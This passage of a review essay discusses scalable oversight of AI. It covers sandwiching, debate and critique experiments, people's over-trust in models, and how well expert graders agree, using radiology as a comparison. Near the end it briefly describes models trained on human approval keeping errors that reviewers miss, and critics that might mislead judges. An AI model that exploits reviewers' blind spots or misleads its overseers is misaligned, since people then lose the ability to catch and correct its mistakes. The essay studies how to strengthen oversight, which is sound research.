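Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of experts. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody can do when supervising a model on an open problem. They dropped one participant from each task who had done better alone than the model, because that person didn't fit the role of non-expert.

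The answer key also let the team find mistakes they would have missed by relying on confidence. Among the participants' combined answers with the highest possible confidence, 19% were wrong on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

### Debate and critique

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks one. Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In critique, which is simpler, one model answers and another looks for flaws. Researchers often compare both with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back.

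*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a combination of debate and critique. A proposer solves a problem and defends the solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks, which a program checks by running tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer must match a hidden grid. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on incorrect ones.

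| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique did about as well as a full debate.

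Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. With a critic present, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in only 16–31% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, compared with 67–82% without one. They acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. They recommend measuring the gap between critic and judge before relying on debate, but measuring it also requires an answer key. A hospital that wanted an AI critic for its draft reports would need CT scans or similar evidence to find out whether the critic was better than its radiologists.

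*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments from people. Most judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, and about half of them started with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while one-sided argument left it at about 50%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but with roughly 90 judges in that condition, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. The team had to know which statement was true to tell whether a judge who changed their mind after a debate had been corrected or misled.

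Some newer work comes closer to the disputes in radiology. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps only questions on which two strong models initially disagree, and has them work toward the truth together instead of defending fixed sides. But these are still reasoning problems with right answers that researchers can use to score the models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes by the human checker. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the checker makes a mistake in carrying it out. Radiologists could estimate those rates only on cases where they already knew the truth.

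### Judges who trust the model too much

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right, then tested whether they could tell when it was wrong. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for people who could question it. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but made no significant difference overall.

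In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% when the model also suggested what to look up. The model was again right 75% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

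Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 data. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy would stop helping once models knew everything their supervisors did. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

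Experts are open to the same bias. Radiologists who see the original report during peer review record far fewer discrepancies than those who read the images blind. In a sandwiching experiment, the experts who check the model's work at the end would also see its answer first, unless the researchers had them do the task independently.

### Experts grading other long answers

Experts in other fields also disagree about long pieces of work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare AI work with a human expert's on tasks such as legal memos and engineering designs. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and grading one comparison took over an hour. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. A tie counts as half agreement with either side, so graders choosing at random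 among "AI", "human" and "tie" would agree 56% of the time.

Experts agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from the human's. Agreement will inevitably decline somewhat as models improve, because experts have less reason to pick the same winner when two pieces of work are equally good. The automatic grader, built on GPT-5, also matched experts' judgments less often for the strongest OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own answers.

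HealthBench, from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric listing the criteria a good answer should meet. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians who judged whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders, and since 77% of all grades were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

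OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from a repeat of the check on a sample. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that physicians scored 0.672 against one another. With physicians, as with radiologists, a grader can agree with individual experts more than they agree with one another and still be no more accurate than they are.

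The check also covers only 34 general criteria. Of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to Google's AI answers, 85% were specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* found that another AI grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria, and the physicians' grades can't show which grader was right.

People agree much more about narrow questions. *RubricsTree* (2026) broke health rubrics into simple yes-or-no items, which raised agreement (kappa) between an automatic grader and six experts from 0.431 to 0.787. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, people almost always agreed about whether the work met each criterion. The table also includes figures that *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports for MedHELM, a collection of clinical tasks.

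| Test | What graders decide | Measure | People with each other | AI grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | Agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| MedHELM | How good an answer is | Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Macro-F1 | 0.672 | 0.709 |
| *MKA* | Whether work meets a criterion | Agreement | 99.8% | 96.2% |

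The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. High agreement on a checklist doesn't show that the list contains the right items. Two radiologists filling in CheXbert's 14 labels could agree on every label for a report that puts the fluid on the wrong side, because the labels don't record side.

### Writing down what experts know

Another approach is to turn experts' reasoning into written standards that an AI judge can apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which builds such judges, did this for AI answers about the news. Senior experts explained how they evaluated examples, and the team turned their explanations into rules. Two other experts then applied the rules separately. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 on the type of source an answer cited and 0.72 on whether the answer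 was neutral. The AI judge matched the final labels with an F1 of 0.81 for source type and 0.86 for neutrality.

The judge was much less reliable at ranking whole answers than individual sources. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' for individual sources, but only 0.37 for the overall sourcing of answers. AI judges without the experts' rules got 0.14 and 0.16, so the rules helped. The drop from sources to answers may be partly statistical, since answers that cite several sources tend to have similar averages.

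A senior expert settled disagreements, leaving one label for each item. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this hides real ambiguity, and that an equally qualified panel might have chosen different labels. The choice of panel can affect a judge's score. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the same AI judge had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another.

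### Four assumptions

Suppose researchers wanted to rank oversight methods on work like radiology reports by how well each method's scores matched experts' scores. They would be relying on four assumptions:

1. An overseer is good if it agrees with experts.
2. Experts agree enough to define the target.
3. Their disagreement is noise that averages out.
4. Errors can be added with one set of weights.

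Few researchers would defend all of these as stated, and the evidence from radiology counts against each of them to a different degree.

### Agreement as the goal

In the ultrasound study of lung lesions, the model and the radiologists made the same mistakes more often than chance would explain. Scoring an overseer by its agreement with experts would reward it for repeating such mistakes and penalize it for noticing a tumor like Tracey's.

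The best defense of treating expert answers as correct is that sandwiching uses tasks where experts are far better than non-experts. If experts are right 90% of the time, their mistakes are unlikely to explain why people improved from 57% to 75% with a model's help. This is a good defense of early experiments, but it gets weaker as the overseer approaches the experts' level, because more of the remaining disagreements will be expert errors, and scalable oversight is meant for models beyond that level.

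### Whether experts agree enough

How well radiologists agree depends on the question. In the study by Duggan and colleagues, they agreed far better about fractures than about nodules on the same films. Debate and similar oversight methods break a hard problem into smaller ones, on the assumption that a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect experts to keep disagreeing about some of the pieces.

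Researchers can respond to disagreement by asking questions that experts do agree on, such as which of several versions of a CT report is best. Bowkis and colleagues point out that breaking up a problem also helps, as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

This reply works well for identifying bad overseers, just as films on which the panel was unanimous revealed Gemini 3's mistakes about tubes and pacemakers. It works less well for choosing between two good overseers, because they will differ mainly on borderline cases. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about borderline answers, though they mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad ones.

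### Whether disagreement averages out

Chan and colleagues showed that some disagreement between radiologists comes from differences in skill, so simply averaging their judgments gives the less skilled readers too much influence. Averaging also preserves habits that most radiologists share, such as leaving an already known enlarged heart out of the report.

But a lot of disagreement is noise, like the inconsistency of the radiologist who graded the same COVID-19 films twice. Averaging several experts' judgments is therefore usually better than relying on one expert, as the panels' majority votes showed.

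HealthBench is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The choice of criterion explains 15.8%, and they attribute the remaining 81.8% to the particular case. The 81.8% overstates the disagreement because their model doesn't separate out differences between answers that physicians agree about. If two physicians disagree 22.5% of the time, the variance within a case is half of that, about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of it.

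No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of that 60% is inconsistency and how much is a settled difference of opinion. Asking more physicians would average out the inconsistency, but where opinions are settled it would only show which one is more common.

Missing information may be easier to fix. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked important facts, 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Money for extra graders might be better spent on giving the existing ones more context, such as the earlier X-rays that some blind studies withheld.

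### Whether one set of weights is enough

Radiologists who agree about every error can still disagree about which report is better, and how much an error should count varies from patient to patient.

Rubrics can allow for differences between patients. HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points, so the same omission can lose an answer many points in one conversation and none in another. But the physicians whose grades Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed judged only whether an answer met a criterion, so we can't tell from their agreement whether they would have assigned the same points.

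Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, although macro-F1 doesn't give that mistake extra weight. Where debate helped, judges endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so debate would have scored better under almost any reasonable weights. Evaluating a method that reduced one kind of mistake by making more of the other would require choosing the weights explicitly.

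### How supervising stronger AI differs from radiology

Radiologists sometimes get later evidence, such as the CT scan that revealed Tracey's tumor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers have no equally safe way to discover their mistakes, since the evidence that a safety assessment was wrong might be a dangerous model already in use. A mistake that all the experts shared could therefore go undetected much longer than it would in radiology. Code and mathematical proofs, however, are easier to check than radiology reports, because tests and proof checkers are quicker than a CT scan and usually more conclusive. The radiology example therefore overstates how hard it is to oversee that kind of work.

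Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't, treating the experts' verdict as the correct answer. Reading X-rays might be a suitable task, but only in cases where the experts' verdict can be checked against later evidence.

Radiologists also share a standard vocabulary and look for a fairly short list of findings. Even so, rewording a reference report can change which model ranks first. Experts reviewing a research plan or a safety argument may not agree on where one claim ends and the next begins, so automatic scores will probably be less reliable there. On the other hand, well-designed AI output could be easier to grade in one respect, because developers can tell a model to list its claims separately, give evidence for each one and answer questions about them. Radiologists wrote the archived reports for busy doctors,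 and graders have no way to ask follow-up questions of a report from 2014.

The graders in most of the radiology studies could have written the reports themselves. People supervising a stronger model may not understand its work well enough to notice its errors, and they might all miss the same ones. High agreement among them would be weaker evidence of accuracy than high agreement among radiologists. Training could make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a model trained on human approval will tend to keep the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch.

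However, weaker judges can get help from an AI critic, which the radiologists in most blind studies did not have. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a good critic can partly make up for a judge's lack of ability, at least on problems with checkable answers. Their critics had no incentive to mislead the judge, so the results don't show how a judge would do with a critic that had one.
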